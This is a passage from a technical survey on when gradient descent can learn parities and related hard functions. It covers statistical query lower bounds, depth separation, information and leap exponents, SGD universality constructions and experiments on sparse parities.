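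There is one such network for every set of $k$ inputs, where $k=\log_2 m$. With 100 inputs and 256 hidden units, $k=8$ and there are about 186 billion of these networks. That is far fewer than the $10^{30}$ parities on 100 bits, and doubling the hidden layer only raises $k$ by one. Goel and colleagues also had to show that the functions aren't nearly zero everywhere, since otherwise a network that always outputs zero would approximate them well. The typical size of $f_S$ shrinks no faster than a power of $1/m$. They report that Diakonikolas and colleagues independently proved a stronger bound, exponential in the number of hidden units.

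In one experiment, the target was a network with 14 inputs and 128 hidden units, and the network trained to learn it had 640 hidden units. The trained network fitted its 6,000 training examples almost perfectly but had a high error on new ones.

The theorem for real-valued labels covers only *correlational* queries, meaning queries for the average of $y\,q(x)$. Other queries add nothing when labels are $\pm1$, but a learner with real-valued labels could get more information by also asking about $y^2$ or $y^3$. Goel and colleagues note that some large families of uncorrelated polynomials are easy to learn with more general queries, so a lack of correlation can't rule out every statistical query algorithm. The bound applies to gradients of the squared loss because they need only correlational queries. For random $\pm1$ labels whose probabilities depend on the network's output, Goel and colleagues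 prove a bound against all statistical queries.

### Deep functions that oscillate too fast

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, used a simple function to show what extra layers can do. The triangle map

$$t(z)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\tfrac12)\big)$$

rises from 0 to 1 as $z$ goes from 0 to $\tfrac12$, then falls back to 0 at $z=1$. Feeding its output back into it gives two peaks, because the inner triangle sweeps across the whole interval once on the way up and once on the way down. Each further composition doubles the count, so $k$ of them give $2^{k-1}$ peaks. Twenty compositions take 60 units and produce 524,288 peaks.

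A shallow network needs many more units to follow all those peaks, because adding a unit to a layer adds bends while adding a layer multiplies them. For a one-dimensional input, a network with a single hidden layer has at most one bend per ReLU unit, so it would need about a million units. Telgarsky proves that for every $k$ there is a network with about $2k^3$ layers that no ReLU network with $k$ layers and up to $2^k$ units can approximate to within an average error of $1/64$.

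In *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) asked whether gradient descent can train a deep network to learn a function that the network can represent. They take the sign of $t^n(x_1)-\tfrac12$, where $t^n$ is the triangle map composed $n$ times. In their version of the target, the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into $2^n$ stripes labelled alternately $+1$ and $-1$, and the inputs are uniform.

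The argument for this target relies on smoothness rather than on counting candidates, because the target is known in advance. The part of the gradient that depends on the target is again a list of correlations between the target and the output's derivatives $g_j(x)$. Suppose that $g_j$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of $x_1$. Two neighbouring stripes have opposite labels and nearly the same $g_j$, so their contributions almost cancel. Summing over the pairs shows that the correlation is at most $L/2^{n+1}$ in size, which is about $L$ divided by two million when $n=20$.

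With standard random initialization, $L$ is modest, so the gradient is tiny and the weights hardly move, which keeps $L$ modest. Malach and colleagues prove that after any polynomial number of steps, the loss has fallen by less than one over any polynomial in $n$.

The general theorem uses shallow networks in place of stripes. A sufficiently wide three-layer network can approximate any function that changes slowly enough. So if some $g_j$ had a noticeable correlation with the target, a three-layer network would too. In this setting, even if a deep network can represent the target, gradient descent on it fails whenever no three-layer network, including very wide ones, does slightly better on the target than always outputting zero.

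The theorem assumes exact gradients of the population loss. It also assumes a fixed number of inputs, because the width of the three-layer network grows exponentially with that number. The hidden units must be smooth, so the proof doesn't formally cover ReLU. The theorem also doesn't apply to many functions that separate deep from shallow networks, because shallow networks approximate them poorly but still better than chance.

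*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that Telgarsky's representation is small. If the triangle's height is at most one half, its output never passes the next triangle's peak, so composing it produces no new peaks. The oscillations depend on each layer amplifying the output of the one before. The paper measures the size of a representation by a norm on functions instead of by the number of units, and proves that this norm grows exponentially with the number of compositions, whatever the network's depth.

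### One hidden direction and the information exponent

For many functions, the initial signal is weak but not exponentially small. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, worked out how many examples training needs in such cases. In their main example, the label is $f(v\cdot x)$, where $f$ is known, $v$ is a hidden vector of length 1, and $x$ has $N$ standard Gaussian coordinates. The learner trains a single unit $f(w\cdot x)$, also with $|w|=1$, and uses each example once.

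For Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials do the job that parities do for bits. The first three are $z$, $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$, apart from constant factors, and they are mutually uncorrelated. If $u_j$ is the correlation between $f$ and the $j$-th one, the population loss without label noise is

$$L(w)=2\sum_{j\ge1}u_j^2\,(1-m^j),\qquad m=w\cdot v.$$

The loss depends on the weights only through the overlap $m$. At a random start, $|m|$ is about $1/\sqrt N$, so the term with the lowest power of $m$ dominates. The *information exponent* $k$ is the smallest $j\ge1$ for which $u_j$ isn't zero. The initial slope in $m$ is proportional to $m^{k-1}$, or about $N^{-(k-1)/2}$.

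Ben Arous and colleagues prove that training needs about $N$ examples when the exponent is 1, about $N\log N$ when it is 2, and about $N^{k-1}$ when it is $k\ge3$. Up to logarithmic factors, this many examples is sufficient and, for suitably small steps, necessary.

A small change in $f$ can therefore greatly increase the number of examples needed. The function $z^3$ has exponent 1, because it correlates with $z$. Subtracting $3z$ removes that correlation and leaves a function with exponent 3. With 3,000 inputs, that number rises from on the order of 3,000 examples to on the order of nine million.

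Training uses nearly all of its data in the initial search for the direction. When the exponent is at least 2, the share of the data that training uses after reaching a substantial overlap tends to zero as $N$ grows. In simulations with 3,000 inputs and $f(z)=z^3-3z$, runs from a random start received 90 million examples and used almost all of them in the search. Runs that began with an overlap of 0.5 received 1.5 million examples and converged rapidly.

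The information exponent describes how the number of samples needed grows with $N$ for a fixed $f$, but it ignores constant factors, which can be large. For the cosine target from earlier, with $w^*$ of length 1, the exponent is only 2, but $u_2$ is below one ten-millionth. As $w^*$ gets longer, $u_2$ shrinks exponentially with the square of its length.

### Partial credit, staircases and leaps

What makes a function easy is partial credit. A target gives partial credit if a network that has found part of its structure already has a lower loss than one that has found none. Compare two functions of three bits hidden among $d$:

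$$x_1x_2x_3\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3.$$

For the first function, a network that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of 1, and no function of only $x_1$ and $x_2$ does better. The second function is called a staircase. Its three terms are uncorrelated, so the error falls from 3 to 2 once the network outputs $x_1$, to 1 once it adds $x_1x_2$, and to 0 once it adds the last term.

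Each step also makes the next one easier. Early in training, a term with $k$ bits gives each bit's weight a slope proportional to the product of the other $k-1$ weights. Random starting weights are about $1/\sqrt d$, so the slope is about $d^{-(k-1)/2}$. For $x_1x_2x_3$ with $d=100$, it is about 0.01 for each bit. In the staircase, the term $x_1$ gives the first bit's weight a slope that doesn't shrink with $d$, so that weight grows quickly. Once that weight is large, $x_1x_2$ gives the second bit's weight a strong slope, and then $x_1x_2x_3$ does the same for the third.

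In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) trained the same five-layer ReLU network, with the same settings, on the product of ten bits hidden among 30 and on the ten-step staircase that ends in that product. The network learned the staircase to almost zero error but made no real progress on the product alone. As it learned the staircase, the Fourier coefficients of its output appeared in order of degree, from one bit up to ten. The researchers also prove that training can learn functions with this staircase structure in polynomial time, although the proof uses a network with squared units and random sparse connections, trained one layer at a time.

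Many functions have some steps missing. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure the largest gap. List the sets of bits $S_1,\dots,S_r$ whose Fourier coefficients aren't zero, in whatever order is most favourable, and count how many new bits each set brings in. The *leap complexity* is the largest of these counts:

$$\mathrm{Leap}(f)=\min_{\text{orderings}}\;\max_i\;\big|S_i\setminus(S_1\cup\dots\cup S_{i-1})\big|.$$

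The three-bit staircase has leap 1 and $x_1x_2x_3$ has leap 3. The function $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ has leap 2, because the second term brings in two new bits. But $x_1+x_2x_3x_4$ has leap 3, because the second term doesn't contain $x_1$, so all three of its bits are new.

Their conjecture is that SGD on a standard network, with a new example at each step, needs about

$$d^{\max(\mathrm{Leap}(f)-1,\,1)}$$

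steps when the target depends on a fixed number of the $d$ inputs. With $d=100$, this gives on the order of 10,000 steps for $x_1x_2x_3$ and 100 for the staircase. The conjecture excludes certain exceptional choices of coefficients, for which the terms cancel in unhelpful ways. The proof covers a class of functions of Gaussian inputs, two-layer networks and a modified form of SGD. A version of the leap for Gaussian inputs agrees with the information exponent when there is one hidden direction, and also handles several.

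In a simulation with 100 bits, the target had terms with 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each containing all the bits of the previous one. The error stayed level for long stretches and dropped whenever the network found the next group of bits. A flat loss curve can therefore mean that training is progressing toward the next group, but it's impossible to tell from the curve alone whether the network will find it in a practical amount of time.

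Gradient descent may also fail on a function whose simpler terms are missing, even when another algorithm can learn it from its more complex terms. In their 2021 paper, Abbe and colleagues consider a staircase whose lower steps are missing and whose top step is the product of all $n$ bits. A statistical query learner can start from the top step, which is known to be present, and remove one bit at a time to find the next one down, checking at most $n$ possibilities at each step. They conjecture that gradient descent on standard networks fails when both the missing and the remaining parts are long, because it has to start from the bottom.

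### Reusing data and transforming labels

The information exponent is a property of a particular training method, which uses squared loss and sees each example once. Since 2024, several groups have shown that other gradient methods can do much better on some of the same functions. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) summarises and extends this work.

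The improvement comes from using queries that aren't correlational. Take $y=z^3-3z$, where $z=v\cdot x$ is the hidden coordinate. The average of $y\,z$ is zero, so the information exponent isn't 1, but the average of $y^3z$ is 324. A learner that cubes the labels first therefore gets a strong signal about $v$ from the start.

Using an example twice can have a similar effect without explicitly changing the labels. The first step moves the weights by an amount proportional to $y$, so at the second step the unit's response to the same input has shifted by an amount that depends on $y$. The new gradient therefore contains higher powers of $y$. Chen and colleagues report that two groups, Lee and colleagues and Arnaboldi and colleagues, showed in 2024 that networks can use these terms to learn polynomials of one hidden direction from about $d$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

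Once the learner can transform labels, the number of examples it needs depends on the *generative exponent*, which Damian and colleagues introduced in 2024. This is the lowest degree at which a Hermite polynomial of the hidden coordinate correlates with some function of the label. If it equals $s$, statistical query algorithms need about $d^{\max(s/2,1)}$ examples. Chen and colleagues give a gradient-based method for two-layer networks that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. The table compares their method with ordinary one-pass SGD, omitting logarithmic factors.

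| Target | Information exponent | Examples, one-pass SGD | Generative exponent | Examples, best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z^3$ | 1 | $d$ | 1 | $d$ |
| $z^2$ | 2 | $d$ | 2 | $d$ |
| $z^3-3z$ | 3 | $d^2$ | 1 | $d$ |
| $z^2e^{-z^2}$ | 4 | $d^3$ | 4 | $d^2$ |

The third row changes the most. Its target, $z^3-3z$, had looked hard only because of the training method. The generative exponent of a polynomial is never above 2, so a polynomial with a high information exponent doesn't inherently need many examples. The target in the last row does need many, even with the better method. In experiments on that target, Chen and colleagues found that the number of examples needed grew roughly as $d^2$, as the theory predicts.

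Reusing data may also reduce the number of examples needed for functions with large leaps. Abbe and colleagues (2023) conjecture that about $d^{\max(\mathrm{Leap}/2,\,1)}$ examples are enough if training makes several passes over them. For $x_1x_2x_3$, that would mean $d^{1.5}$ instead of $d^2$. But transforming the labels of a parity does not help, because they take only two values.

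## Is the failure built into gradient descent or into ordinary networks?

SGD doesn't quite fit the statistical query model, because it computes its updates from particular examples instead of averages over all the data. On a specially constructed network, SGD can use this difference to learn anything that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parity. The failure therefore comes from using gradient steps on ordinary networks with ordinary random starting weights, not from gradient steps alone. Theorems about that combination need tools other than statistical queries.

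### A network that runs another algorithm

Suppose some algorithm learns a class of functions in polynomial time from polynomially many examples. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that SGD can then do almost equally well on a suitable network of polynomial size, using one example per step. The network's starting weights don't depend on the target function. For parity, Gaussian elimination is one such algorithm.

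The construction uses gradient steps to write to memory. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, give a simple version of the trick. Take $n$ weights that all start at zero, and let the output on the bits $b_1,\dots,b_n$ be

$$f_w(b)=1-\sum_{i=1}^n w_i b_i .$$

At the start, the output is 1 for every input, so an example with label 1 has no error and doesn't change the weights. An example with label 0 has an error of 1, and under the squared loss $\tfrac12(f_w(b)-y)^2$ the derivative with respect to $w_i$ is $-b_i$. One step of size 1 changes each $w_i$ from 0 to $b_i$, so the weights become a copy of the input. If the input is 0110 with label 0, the weights become 0, 1, 1 and 0.

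The full network reserves a separate block of weights for each step. One part works as a clock. It makes the output depend on the next unused block, so only that block has a nonzero gradient. Other parts do the computing. A polynomial-size circuit can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm, and a subnetwork can imitate the circuit. For parity, these subnetworks read the stored examples, carry out the elimination and work out the label of a new input. Training must not change them, so the construction keeps their units on flat stretches of the activation function, where the slope is zero. Abbe and colleagues use a special activation function with five linear pieces, including a flat one in the middle. With ReLU units, their design would need some frozen weights.

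The network doesn't store examples it already labels correctly, so the stored examples could be a biased sample. Abbe and Sandon correct for this by adding random bits to the inputs. Parity doesn't need the correction, because each stored example is still an exact equation and elimination can work even if all the examples have the same label.

A network that learns parity has to be larger than one that only computes it, because elimination has to store about $n$ equations of $n$ bits each. Raz proved that any learner with much less memory than $n^2$ bits needs exponentially many examples. Abbe and Sandon conclude from this, in *On the universality of deep learning* (a shorter version of the same work), that networks with far fewer than $n^2/\log n$ connections can't learn parity in polynomial time by SGD, whatever their starting weights. Their own construction has size about $n^2$ and about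 $\log n$ layers. Computing a known parity takes only about $3n$ connections, if one unit adds up the bits and passes the total to the units of the zigzag.

The construction also works with imprecise arithmetic. It tolerates an error of up to $1/(n^2t)$ in every weight at each of $t$ steps, which is about 0.0000003 for 100 bits and 300 steps. With population gradients, however, the exponentially small noise mentioned earlier prevents learning. Abbe and Sandon prove this for large enough $n$, fewer than $2^{n/10}$ steps and a noise variance of at least $2^{-n/10}$. At 300 bits, these limits are about a billion steps and a standard deviation of 0.00003. The theorem applies to any network of polynomial size and any starting weights, including those used in the construction.

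None of this makes parity learnable by gradient descent in the sense defined at the beginning, which requires a standard random start. The constructed starting weights contain no information about $S$, but they encode a complete learning algorithm, and the gradient steps only record data for that algorithm. Abbe and colleagues say the construction looks nothing like deep learning in practice. Still, because the construction exists, any proof that parity is hard for SGD must assume something about the batches and the precision of the gradients, or about the network and its starting weights.

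### Batch size and precision

With one example per step, it is easy to see how a gradient can carry the whole example. With a batch of 1,000, the network receives only an average, and whether it can recover individual examples depends on how precisely it knows that average. Abbe and colleagues clip each entry of the gradient to the range from $-1$ to $1$ and round it to a multiple of a number $r$. For batches of $B$ fresh examples, they prove two results:

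- If $r<1/(8B)$, training can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples.
- If $B$ is well above $\log(n)/r^2$, training is no more powerful than statistical queries with a tolerance of about $r$. This assumes that the size of the network and the number of steps are polynomial in $n$.

For a batch of 1,000, the first condition requires $r$ to be below 0.000125. Thirteen bits are enough, since $2^{-13}$ is about 0.000122.

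The reason for this threshold is that the share of a batch with some property is always a multiple of $1/B$. If the learner knows the share to within less than $1/(2B)$, rounding gives the exact number of examples with that property. (The stricter limit of $1/(8B)$ allows for the errors that arise when gradients take the place of queries.)

With exact counts, the learner can extract a single example. Each example is a string of $n+1$ bits, with the label first. The learner picks a prefix and finds out how many examples in the batch begin with it, and how many of those have a 1 in each later position. If exactly one example matches, the counts give the rest of its bits. If several match, the learner lengthens the prefix by one bit, choosing 0 or 1 with probability proportional to its count in that position, and continues with a new batch. If none match, it tries the same prefix on another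 batch.

For uniform inputs, each additional bit halves the expected number of matches. With batches of 1,000, a single match becomes likely once the prefix has about ten bits, and extracting one example takes about a dozen batches on average. About 120 examples almost certainly determine a hidden parity on 100 bits, so about 1,500 batches are enough. The gradient version takes roughly twice as many batches because each step can use examples of only one label. The statistical query bound for the same parity, with a tolerance of 0.001, was around $10^{24}$ queries.

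These numbers don't contradict each other, because the two models treat sampling error differently. In a batch of 1,000, the average of a quantity with values $\pm1$ typically differs from its population value by about 0.03. The statistical query model treats this difference as an error that an adversary may choose. The extraction procedure uses the difference, because the difference depends on which examples were in the batch.

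The second threshold is far from the first. With 13 bits of precision and $n=100$, $\log(n)/r^2$ is about 300 million, and only batches well above that size are certain to reduce training to statistical queries. With a batch of 1,000, the same guarantee requires coarser gradients, with $r$ well above 0.07, which leaves fewer than four bits of precision. Nobody has determined how powerful training is between the two thresholds.

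Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers have 24 significant bits, which is enough in principle to meet the first condition for batches of up to about two million examples. So in many training runs, the gradients are precise enough to carry information about individual examples. Ordinary networks still fail to learn large parities because nothing in them decodes that information.

Abbe and colleagues prove that gradient descent can also imitate any algorithm that learns from a fixed set of examples when it uses the whole set at every step instead of drawing fresh random batches. The precision must be finer than 1/(8m), where m is the number of examples. Their result in the opposite direction is weaker for a fixed set than for fresh batches, because the number of examples it requires grows with the number of weights and steps rather than with the logarithm of that number.

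### Why a fixed parity is hard

In another respect, the statistical query bound is too weak. The counting argument shows that every method fails on some parities, but not that any particular parity is hard. For example, a method that always outputs the full parity, which covers all $n$ bits, learns that function without any queries. Ordinary networks still fail on it, as they did on the dot images. Any fixed function can be learned this way, so a proof of failure on one has to be about a specific kind of network and training.

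Shoshani and Shamir give such a proof for networks with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units. All the weights start as independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each step follows the exact population gradient and adds fresh Gaussian noise with the same $\sigma$. The loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}[N(x)\,p_S(x)],$$

which is 0 for a network that always outputs zero and $-1$ for one that computes the parity. They prove that if $S$ is large enough, the loss after $T$ steps of size $\eta$ is still within $e^{-|S|/18}$ of zero, except with probability at most

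$$\Big(\frac{\eta\sqrt T}{2\sigma}+T+2\Big)\,e^{-|S|/18}.$$

This holds for every sufficiently large $S$, including the full set.

The proof begins with a single hidden unit. A ReLU unit has slope 1 when its total is positive and slope 0 otherwise, so its gradient depends on the target through averages like

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p_S(x)\,\mathbf 1\{w\cdot x>0\}\big],$$

where the second factor is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. This average is a Fourier coefficient of a threshold function.

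For some weights the coefficient isn't small. If all the weights are equal, the unit is on when most of the bits are $+1$, so its state depends only on the number of ones. The label alternates as that number rises, so the contributions of successive counts largely cancel, but the sum stops abruptly in the middle and leaves a remainder. For the full parity on 101 bits, the coefficient is about 0.04. Gaussian weights blur this cutoff, so inputs just above the threshold contain many different numbers of ones, and their labels cancel as well. Shoshani and Shamir prove that the mean squared coefficient over Gaussian weights is below $6e^{-|S|/4}$. For 101 bits, the typical coefficient is therefore less than 0.00001.

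To prove this, they write the squared coefficient as the average, over two independent inputs $x$ and $x'$, of $p_S(x)\,p_S(x')$ times the probability that a random unit is on for both inputs. By symmetry, that probability depends only on the overlap $x\cdot x'=\sum_i x_ix'_i$, so they expand it in powers of the overlap. A term contributes only if it contains the product $x_ix'_i$ for every $i$ in $S$, since otherwise some bit averages to zero. Powers below $|S|$ therefore contribute nothing, and the remaining ones have an exponentially small sum. For the full parity, the first power that can contribute carries a factor of $n!/n^n$, which shrinks roughly like $e^{-n}$.

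With gradients this small, the added noise dominates, and the weights follow something close to a random walk. But training could in principle drift into a region where the gradient is large. To rule this out, Shoshani and Shamir compare real training with an imaginary run in which they replace every gradient shorter than $e^{-|S|/18}$ by zero. The two runs have nearly the same distribution of outcomes. The imaginary run is a pure random walk until it reaches a region with larger gradients, and it is very unlikely to reach one within $T$ steps because such regions are so rare.

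How large $S$ must be depends on the network and the length of training. The theorem requires at least 30 input bits and

$$|S|\ge 72\,\max\{\ln(6mn\sigma),\ \ln(5mn\sigma^2(T+1))\}.$$

For 1,000 hidden units, 100,000 steps and the usual starting variance of $1/n$, the second logarithm is larger, at about 20, so $S$ must contain at least about 1,440 bits. A smaller $\sigma$ relaxes this condition, but the stated failure probability is below 1 only if $e^{|S|/18}$ exceeds $T+2$, which for 100,000 steps requires at least 208 bits. In experiments, training stalls at around 30 bits. The theorem therefore explains why difficulty grows exponentially with the size of a fixed parity, but its constants are much too loose to explain the failures seen in experiments.

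The noise is also stronger than in normal training, because every step adds noise as large as the starting weights. The proof relies on the linear loss, which keeps the distribution of the weights close to symmetric. For the squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir prove a similar result only for a single ReLU unit. Such a unit can't compute a parity. When $|S|$ is even and at least 4, it can lower the loss from 1 to $1-1/(8|S|^2)$, but training doesn't achieve even this small improvement.

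### Starting weights of plus or minus one

The failure depends on the Gaussian start assumed in the proof. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) shows that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can learn the full parity if each hidden weight starts at $+1$ or $-1$, chosen at random.

With such weights, a unit's total is the number of positions where the input agrees with the weights minus the number where it disagrees. The product of the input bits equals the product of the weights if the number of disagreements is even, and has the opposite sign if it is odd. The label therefore alternates as the total rises, just as it does when all the weights are equal. A threshold unit with weights $\pm1$ on 101 bits again has a correlation of about 0.04 with the full parity, and this shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of bits $n$ grows.

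In the simplest version of the theorem, training changes only the output weights, which start at zero. One step of gradient descent on the population loss, again the negative correlation, makes each output weight proportional to its unit's correlation with the target. With enough units, the network's output then has the correct sign on every input. On the order of $n^4$ ReLU units suffice, or $n^2$ if each unit's output is capped at 5. Abbe and colleagues extend the result to parities that leave out a fixed number $a$ of the bits, with about $n^{4+2\lceil a/2\rceil}$ units. They also prove that SGD with the hinge loss learns the full parity when it trains both layers.

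The same architecture fails with Gaussian starting weights. From these weights, noisy gradient descent on the correlation loss provably beats guessing by at most an exponentially small amount on any parity that covers at least half the bits, as long as the width and the number of steps grow more slowly than exponentially in $n$.

Abbe and colleagues test how much learning depends on the exact $\pm1$ initialization by adding Gaussian noise to it. The full parity remains learnable if the noise's standard deviation is at most a constant divided by $n$, and becomes unlearnable once it exceeds some fixed constant. Nobody has proved what happens in between. In experiments on 50 bits, networks with three hidden layers trained on the hinge loss showed some learning with noise of 0.1 and 0.2. Accuracy fell as the noise increased, and on longer inputs even these two levels prevented learning.

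Other discrete starting weights failed too, including weights drawn from $-2$, $-1$, $1$ and $2$, and $\pm1$ weights with between a fifth and a half of them set to zero. The arithmetic above suggests why. When the weights have different sizes, the total no longer determines whether the number of disagreements is even. When a first-layer unit has zero weight on even one bit, its correlation with the full parity is exactly zero, because that bit averages to zero.

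The $\pm1$ start doesn't help with parities of intermediate size. A threshold unit's correlation with a parity on 51 of 101 bits is only about $5\times10^{-17}$, compared with 0.04 for the full parity, because the other 50 bits also affect the unit's total. This is consistent with the counting argument. A training method can favour the full parity and all 101 parities that leave out one bit at once, because there are so few of them. But there are about $2\times10^{29}$ ways to choose 51 bits, and no start that treats all the input positions alike can favour more than a tiny fraction of them.

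### Lower bounds for unmodified SGD

The theorems about fixed parities apply to gradient descent with Gaussian noise added to the gradient, and statistical query bounds assume an adversary chooses the error. In ordinary SGD, the noise is the difference between the gradient on the current example and the population gradient. Its size and direction depend on the data and change during training. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) show in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* that treating this noise as adversarial can give badly wrong predictions, even for very easy targets.

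In Barzilai and Shamir's example, the label is a copy of one of $n$ input bits, and the learner has to find out which. Each query returns a vector of averages, with an error of length up to $\tau$, and they prove that a learner needs at least $\tau^2n/2$ queries. Each answer takes about $1/\tau^2$ examples to estimate, so this query model predicts a total of about $n/2$ examples for any $\tau$. With a million bits, that is 500,000 examples. But 30 are enough, because the chance that any wrong bit matches all 30 labels is below 0.1%. Barzilai and Shamir also cite a result by Amid and Warmuth that SGD on a sparsely connected two-layer network finds the bit in about $\log n$ steps.

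They therefore work with SGD itself, using one new example per step and no added noise. Their targets depend on the input only through a few hidden directions. The argument is easiest to follow for a network with a single first-layer unit $w$ and a target with one hidden direction $u$, where $|u|=1$. By the chain rule, the gradient on an example $x_t$ is a number $a_t$ times the input itself, so after $T$ steps

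$$w_T=w_0-\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t\,x_t .$$

If the $a_t$ were constants and the inputs standard Gaussian, this would be a random walk with no preferred direction. The cosine of the angle between $w_T$ and $u$ would then be about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.01 for $n = 10{,}000$, however long the walk lasted.

In reality, $a_t$ depends on the current example and on all the earlier ones. Barzilai and Shamir prove that the conclusion still roughly holds if the population gradient is tiny as long as $w$ is nearly perpendicular to $u$, and if rare, large values of $a_t$ don't dominate the sum. They measure the second condition by the *gradient condition number* $\kappa$, which for a single unit is the largest possible $a_t^2$ divided by its average. After $T$ steps, the length of $w_T$ is at least on the order of $\sqrt{nT}$ times the typical size of $a_t$, while its component along $u$ is at most on the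 order of $\sqrt T$ times the largest size. The cosine therefore stays below about $\sqrt{\kappa/n}$.

A weak population gradient of length $g$ pushes the weights in a consistent direction, so its effect after $T$ steps is proportional to $gT$, while the random part grows like $\sqrt T$. The gradient's effect matches the random part only after about $1/g^2$ steps, which gives the lower bound on training time.

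The general theorem also assumes that no input direction has heavy tails, that the length of the inputs varies little, that the starting weights are independent with variance $1/n$, that the gradients are bounded, and that the step size is small enough. Uniform bits and standard Gaussian inputs satisfy the conditions on the inputs. For two-layer networks with common activation functions such as ReLU and the sigmoid, Barzilai and Shamir prove that $\kappa$ stays bounded in their applications. For deeper networks they have to assume this, and they also need the number of inputs to exceed roughly the square of the number of first-layer units, which means more than about 10,000 inputs for a first layer of 100 units.

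Their clearest application is to the periodic functions from the previous section. The target is $\sin(v\cdot x)$, where $x$ is an $n$-dimensional Gaussian input and $v$ has length $\sqrt n$, and the loss is the negative correlation between the network's output and the target. For large enough $n$, SGD on a two-layer network leaves the loss almost unchanged for at least $e^{n^{1/3}}$ steps, which is about 22,000 steps for $n = 1{,}000$ and 485 million for $n = 8{,}000$. Replacing the hidden units with sine functions doesn't help, even though each unit then has the same form as the target.

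The earlier proof that SGD needs about $n^{k-1}$ examples when the information exponent $k$ is at least 3 assumed weights of length 1 and very small steps. Barzilai and Shamir obtain the same power of $n$ without fixing the length of the weights, and they allow larger steps, up to about $1/\sqrt n$ ignoring logarithmic factors.

These bounds do not limit the network that runs Gaussian elimination, because its $\kappa$ is infinite. Its memory depends on units whose gradients vanish at some steps, which makes the denominator of $\kappa$ zero. Barzilai and Shamir leave open whether only such artificial designs have a large $\kappa$.

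Their method doesn't readily give an exponential bound for the full parity on bits, even though uniform bits satisfy the assumptions about the inputs. The full parity depends only on the direction in which all coordinates are equal. A unit with random $\pm1$ weights is nearly perpendicular to that direction but still correlates noticeably with the target, and training from a $\pm1$ start depends on this correlation to succeed. The gradients of such units are small but not exponentially small, so being nearly perpendicular isn't enough on its own to guarantee exponentially slow training. A proof for Gaussian starts would also have to show that SGD stays away from weights like these. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parities are hard for SGD on an extremely broad class of architectures, but nobody has identified that class.

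## How fast does training find a parity of only a few bits?

The parities that training fails to learn in the previous sections cover dozens or hundreds of bits. When the hidden set is small, ordinary networks trained with plain SGD from standard random starts do learn the parity. A *sparse parity* is a parity of $k$ bits hidden among $n$, with $k$ much smaller than $n$. There are 19,600 possible sets of three bits among 50, and about 10 billion possible sets of ten. For a fixed $k$, the number of sets grows like $n^k$.

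By the same count as for larger parities, 25 examples are enough to identify a parity of three bits among 50 with probability above 99.9%, and 44 are enough for ten bits. The difficulty is finding the right set of bits. The counting argument for statistical queries still applies, with $\binom{n}{k}$ candidates in place of $2^n$, so at a fixed tolerance a learner needs on the order of $n^k$ queries. Trying the sets one by one takes about as many. Nothing in an ordinary network or its starting weights favours small sets, so it isn't obvious that gradient descent should come close to this figure.

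### Experiments on up to 30 bits

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak and colleagues trained fifteen kinds of network on parities of $k$ bits, where $k$ was two, three or four and the input had 10, 20 or 30 bits. Every training step used new examples. Six of the networks had one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units, with either ReLU or $z^k$ as the nonlinear function. Eight were single units with unusual nonlinear functions, such as a zigzag or a sine wave, that let one unit represent a whole parity. The last was a PolyNet, which multiplies $k$ weighted sums of the input together. The researchers also varied the loss function, the distribution of the starting weights and the batch size, from 1 to 1,024.

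They counted a combination as solved if, for at least one of four step sizes, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps. Every combination passed. This standard is lenient, because only the best step size counts and four in five runs can fail, but training was very reliable once the batches were large enough. Two further kinds of network, a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) and networks with only $k$ hidden units, needed batches of at least 16. The transformer learned only a few of the smallest cases with plain SGD, so the researchers trained it with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

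The number of steps grew roughly as $n^{\alpha k}$, where $\alpha$ is a small constant that depends on the architecture, which is close to the statistical query bound. However, the exponent rose when Barak and colleagues tested longer inputs. With a constant step size, the power law doesn't continue indefinitely, so extrapolating from 30 bits to several hundred would underestimate the training time.

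### The Fourier gap

How can the gradient help at all, if a guess that is wrong about one position predicts no better than chance? The answer is that a hidden unit isn't a guess at a single set. Take a ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, and let $h(x)$ be 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The unit is on when most of the bits are $+1$. If the loss is the negative correlation between output and label, its slope along the $i$-th weight is

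$$-\mathbb{E}[p_S(x)\,x_i\,h(x)].$$

For a bit in $S$, the factor $x_i$ appears twice and cancels, which leaves a product of the other $k-1$ bits. For a bit outside $S$, the product has $k+1$ bits. The slope is therefore a Fourier coefficient of $h$ whose degree, the number of bits in the parity, is $k-1$ for relevant bits and $k+1$ for irrelevant ones.

A majority vote correlates slightly with every parity of an odd number of bits, and the correlation shrinks quickly as that number grows. With four bits hidden among 51, the slope is about 0.0011 in size for each relevant bit and 0.00007 for each irrelevant one. Barak and colleagues call this difference the *Fourier gap*. For $k$ relevant bits among $n$, it is on the order of $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so a learner can detect it by averaging over about $n^{k-1}$ examples, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The constants matter in practice.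 For four bits among 51, $n^{k-1}$ is about 130,000, but a rough calculation suggests that reliably picking out all four takes around ten million examples.

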